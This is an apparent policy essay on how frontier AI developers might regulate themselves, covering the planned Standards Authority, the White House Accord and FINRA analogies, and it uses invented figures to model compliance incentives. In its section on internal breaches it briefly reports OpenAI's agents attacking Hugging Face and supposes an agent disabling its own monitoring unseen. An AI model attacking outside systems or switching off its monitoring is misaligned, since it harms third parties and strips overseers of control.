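The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs some, but some in the group doubted the center had the resources to keep up. The Authority does not appear to have opened by early December.

The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, sets firmer dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signers agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. Each company therefore writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor. An auditor's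 approval alone gives little assurance, since DigiNotar passed its yearly audits.

| Body or plan | Who takes part | What it covers | What a developer loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others | Research and safety information | At most, the shared information |
| Hassabis's testing body | Volunteers at first, later every developer that sells frontier models in the United States | Tests before release | Nothing at first, later the American market |
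| Amodei's plan for companies | Frontier developers in democratic countries | Embedded evaluators, common standards, limits on pace | Not specified |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with membership rules undecided | Tests, incident reports, accredited auditors | Not specified |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls, outside audits, board review | No legal penalty |

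### What FINRA can do

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and inspects the firms for compliance. It can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. Expulsion usually ends the business, because federal law, with narrow exceptions, requires brokers that deal with the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

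In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate their own members, and FINRA's predecessor opened the next year. Membership was voluntary, but the law let the association forbid its members to give non-members better prices than they gave the public, so a broker who stayed out lost the trade discount. Competitors who agreed on such a rule by themselves would have risked an antitrust suit. Some brokers still stayed out, and for years the SEC supervised them directly. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory. In the compliance inequality, the 1938 law raised the exclusion loss to the value of the trade discount, and the 1983 law raised it to nearly all of a broker's business.

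In 2024 a federal appeals court also limited that power, temporarily barring FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not put a firm out of business without a government agency checking the decision first.

The Authority would start without any such law. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to the same article, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. As planned, the Authority looks more like the New York Clearing House of 1903 than like FINRA. Most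 trust companies escaped the Clearing House's reserve rule by leaving.

### What the group could hold over each outsider

Most of the computing power an outsider would need comes from companies that are not part of the plan. Nvidia would be the most valuable recruit, and it signed the White House Accord. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called talk of AI destroying humanity "not grounded on science" and irresponsible, so he seems unlikely to refuse to sell to a developer because it failed a safety test.

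Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have their own data centres and models, so neither would suffer much if Anthropic stopped selling it access to Claude. Musk supported Amodei's call in September, which makes SpaceX a possible member. But if he changed his mind, the group could do little to keep SpaceX in.

Chinese developers present a different difficulty, because a safety consortium would have almost nothing left to withhold from them. Anthropic will not sell to companies with majority Chinese ownership, and the US government restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei asks Congress to go further by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending remote access from China to data centres elsewhere, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). These measures may be justified, but DeepSeek would remain shut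 out even if it passed every safety test, so it would lose nothing more by failing one. A consortium could offer access as a reward for passing, but only if the US government gave up part of its policy.

For open-weight developers, the burden of complying matters more than the loss from being excluded. A standard might require developers to watch for misuse and close the accounts of dangerous customers. Nobody can do that for a model that runs on other people's computers, so the only way to comply might be to stop publishing models. For a company whose business depends on publishing them, that would be a much greater burden than a few months of testing. The Authority's planners expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, but could include them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would set the capability threshold, so these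 developers could become subject to a rule their competitors wrote.

Members would also lose something by refusing to deal with an outsider. Anthropic depends on computing power that it rents from SpaceX, and Google would lose rent if it closed its data centres to a competitor. The nuclear operators accepted such losses partly because they feared that a bad accident would bring more regulation on them all. This motive should be weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are asking for regulation. The companies with the most reason to police the industry to keep the government out are those that dislike new rules, such as Meta and Nvidia. Both have signed the Accord, which has no penalty, but neither is known to have joined the plan for the Authority.

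None of the plans yet includes terms for readmission, which is the easiest gap to fill. The Authority could copy Google's policy for certificate issuers, under which an excluded firm may reapply after passing a full audit. An outsider would have reason to apply only if membership offered something it wanted.

### An outsider that rents computing and one that owns it

In an example with invented figures, two outsiders each take in $3 billion a year from models that use $2 billion worth of computing, so each makes $1 billion. The safety standard would cost each of them $200 million a year, and there is a 40 percent chance that the consortium will detect and punish a breach. As punishment, the large cloud companies would stop renting computing to the offender. This form of exclusion would carry the highest legal risk to arrange, but it is also the most powerful one available.

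One outsider rents all its computing. After the refusal, it finds half as much elsewhere, at a price 25 percent higher. It now earns $1.5 billion in revenue and pays $1.25 billion for computing, which leaves a profit of $250 million. The other outsider owns enough chips for 90 percent of its work, so it loses only the 10 percent that relied on rented computing, and 10 percent of its profit.

| | Rents its computing | Owns most of its computing |
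|---|---|---|
| Profit before exclusion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Profit after exclusion | $250 million | $900 million |
| Exclusion loss | $750 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss from a breach | $300 million | $40 million |
| Cost of the standard | $200 million | $200 million |
| Complies? | Yes | No |

The outsider that owns its chips would break the standard even if it were certain to be caught, because exclusion costs it only half as much as compliance. Better detection therefore wouldn't help, and the consortium would have to make the standard cheaper or find something else to withhold. If chip makers also refused to sell to the outsider, its loss would grow as its chips aged, but it could take years to reach $200 million a year, and the dangerous model might exist by then.

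### Breaches inside the company

The chance of punishment is probably lower than 40 percent for some of the breaches that worry people most, because a developer trains its models in private and can use them for its own research long before anyone outside sees them. By contrast, browser makers can read a faulty certificate, and a customer can test a model once it is on sale.

Standards for release do not cover the period when a developer uses a model only internally. An article by the news site Axios, reposted by Ya Libnan, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If they are right, the companies already have dangerous models that customers never use. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training ends before first using a model in research on future models. A competitor that promised the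 same wait could start using its model on the first day without outsiders knowing.

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the victim was an outside company that could complain. If an agent disabled its own monitoring on a company's internal network, there might be no outside victim to report it. Employees sometimes speak up, as two researchers did when they left Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September, but a consortium cannot count on such resignations when it plans inspections.

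Embedded evaluators would help a great deal here because they could inspect training runs and internal logs. They could still miss things, and a company might hide its riskiest project from them. A bigger weakness is that only companies that agree to the scheme would have evaluators, so the consortium, like the New York Clearing House in October 1907, would know less about outsiders than about its most cooperative members.

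The consortium could make the standard easier to enforce by requiring every developer to admit accredited evaluators and act on their findings within a fixed time. Although outsiders can hide a careless training run, they can't hide the absence of evaluators. New York diamond dealers can similarly tell that someone has broken the rules when an arbitration award goes unpaid.

### The reward for not slowing down

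If the members have agreed to slow down, a developer that stays outside saves the cost of tests and auditors and can also use the time to win the members' customers. Suppose an outsider in the earlier example could win business worth $150 million before anyone punished it. Complying would then cost $350 million, including the lost business, which is more than the renter's expected loss of $300 million from staying out. The renter, which had been willing to comply, would now stay out unless the chance of punishment rose from 40 percent to at least 47 percent.

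Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model gives some idea of the stakes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap between two companies is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so six weeks would be between a ninth and a quarter of that lead.

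Google continued to release models in the same period. According to Freedom Bunker, a site openly hostile to Amodei's plan, Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google broke no agreement by releasing them, and they may have been safe. But Google is one of the three companies behind the planned Authority, so even the founders have not yet settled what slowing down would require of each of them.

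Amodei thinks competition can also push companies towards safety. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made the difference. He says once a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, a careless developer loses good engineers without the legal risk of a boycott or the problem of boycott members that cheat.

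The evidence for this is Amodei's account of his own company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to name a practice that Anthropic likes, whether or not it was why they chose the company. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so makes other developers hurry. Recruitment may well spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing risk reports. It seems much less likely to persuade a company to leave its newest model idle for three months while competitors use theirs.

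### Who should write the rules

The main argument for self-regulation is speed. Supporters would rather have an imperfect industry body in 2027 than a good law some years later. Amodei wrote in September that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route". Developers also employ many of the people who understand the newest models and have the computers needed to test them.

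Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading American companies a "cartel" operating under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has an interest of his own, but the question is fair because the Authority's founders would decide which models to assess, who may audit them and perhaps who may join. Once the Authority opened, it would be fairly easy to look for signs that its standard protected the founders. One worrying sign would be that it only ever found fault with other developers' models, whereas a finding against a founder's model in the first year would be reassuring.

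李 quotes a sceptic who once worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thinks that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution mainly to answer public worry, whether or not it can solve the problem. The number of announcements since July makes this somewhat more plausible. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

Many of those who want a law with penalties are also setting up the voluntary schemes. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the White House Accord but warns that even one company breaking its promises is enough to endanger the public. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he writes. His proposed law would require companies to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run compulsory tests, and the government could block a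 model whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, also says there is no way forward without regulation.

Some legislators think this does not go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could switch it off. David Sacks made his complaint about fixed costs partly on behalf of businesses that adapt small models. Ya Libnan gives the usual answer, that small models can also be dangerous because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards.

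Supporters of self-regulation are right that a private body can start sooner, and it could do useful work by writing tests and accrediting auditors. A later law could adopt both. But the plans include no penalty for violations, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own warning about a single company that breaks its word. Gomez's objection also applies to a law if the same three companies draft it, though a legislature has to hear from other companies too.

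### Testing as a condition of sale

A government can withhold permission to sell in its market, and a developer cannot replace that permission with its own chips. Take the outsider in the earlier example that owned most of its computing, and suppose it earns $400 million of its $1 billion profit in the United States. If it must pass a test before selling there, it cannot expect to skip the test unnoticed. It would accept a standard that cost up to $400 million a year, whereas the cloud companies' refusal could not make it accept one that cost $200 million.

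Market access gives the government little control over models that a developer never sells. Amodei's law would cover those models directly, and American inspectors could enforce it because they can reach the companies and most of their computers. The law would do nothing about a foreign developer that sold nothing in the United States. An open-weight developer abroad could also publish its model for Americans to download.

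The European Union already has such a law. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them or require them to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how readily it will use them.

### Rules shared by middle powers

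A country with a small AI industry has less bargaining power by itself. If it provides 3 percent of the outsider's profit, or $30 million, the outsider would rather leave than spend $200 million to meet the standard. Ten such countries acting together could take away $300 million, so the outsider would comply.

The British government hopes to organise something like this. It holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and wants to use it to form a regulatory coalition of the willing, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement at the Manchester summit next November. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. None of this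 yet commits any government to keep an unsafe model out of its market. The principles that developers helped to launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December are not meant to shape regulation.

A developer shut out of ten countries cannot make up the loss by selling in an eleventh, because it could have sold there anyway. One lenient country therefore weakens market rules much less than one lenient supplier weakens a suppliers' boycott. The browser makers' rules have the same advantage.

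But each country in the coalition has to be willing to do without the excluded model. If other leading developers pass the tests, the country's businesses can use their models and lose little. If no leading developer passes, the country loses access to the best AI and will be tempted to grant exceptions. A member of Nordhaus's climate club, by contrast, makes money from the tariff it charges. The United States might also retaliate on behalf of its companies. A coalition would do best to begin with a standard that at least two or three frontier developers already meet.

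### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to write standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be optional. As an incentive, a certified developer would be protected from claims for damages when a customer misused its model. It would lose that protection if the private body withdrew its certificate.

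This works by excluding outsiders from a legal protection. Members do not have to turn away customers, so they cannot gain by cheating on a boycott, and outsiders cannot get the protection elsewhere because only the state can grant it. It might even attract open-weight developers, who cannot control what users do with their models and so have more to fear from the claims it covers.

The incentive to join depends on how likely developers think they are to lose in court. If a developer thinks it has a one-in-fifty chance each year of having to pay $10 billion, protection is worth about $200 million a year to it, just enough to cover the cost of meeting the standard in the example. If it thinks the chance is one in five hundred, protection is worth $20 million a year and it will stay out. American courts have decided few cases about misused models, so a developer could reasonably believe either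 figure.

The protection would also mean that a person whom a customer harmed with a certified model could no longer recover damages from its developer, and the developer would have less reason to take precautions that the standard had overlooked. The private bodies might compete for developers by setting weaker requirements. Ball answers that the government could revoke the licence of a negligent body, and that developers who had been reckless or deceitful would lose their protection. Both safeguards need a government that can tell good oversight from bad, but the scheme was supposed to rely on private bodies for much of that expertise. Under Amodei's proposal, by contrast, a company that met every requirement could still face a liability claim, according to InfoCom.

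Neither protection from American lawsuits nor a threat to close the American or British market would mean much to a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home. Such a developer would have to answer to its own government. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. They have not agreed on a common safety standard, or on what either would do about a company that broke one.
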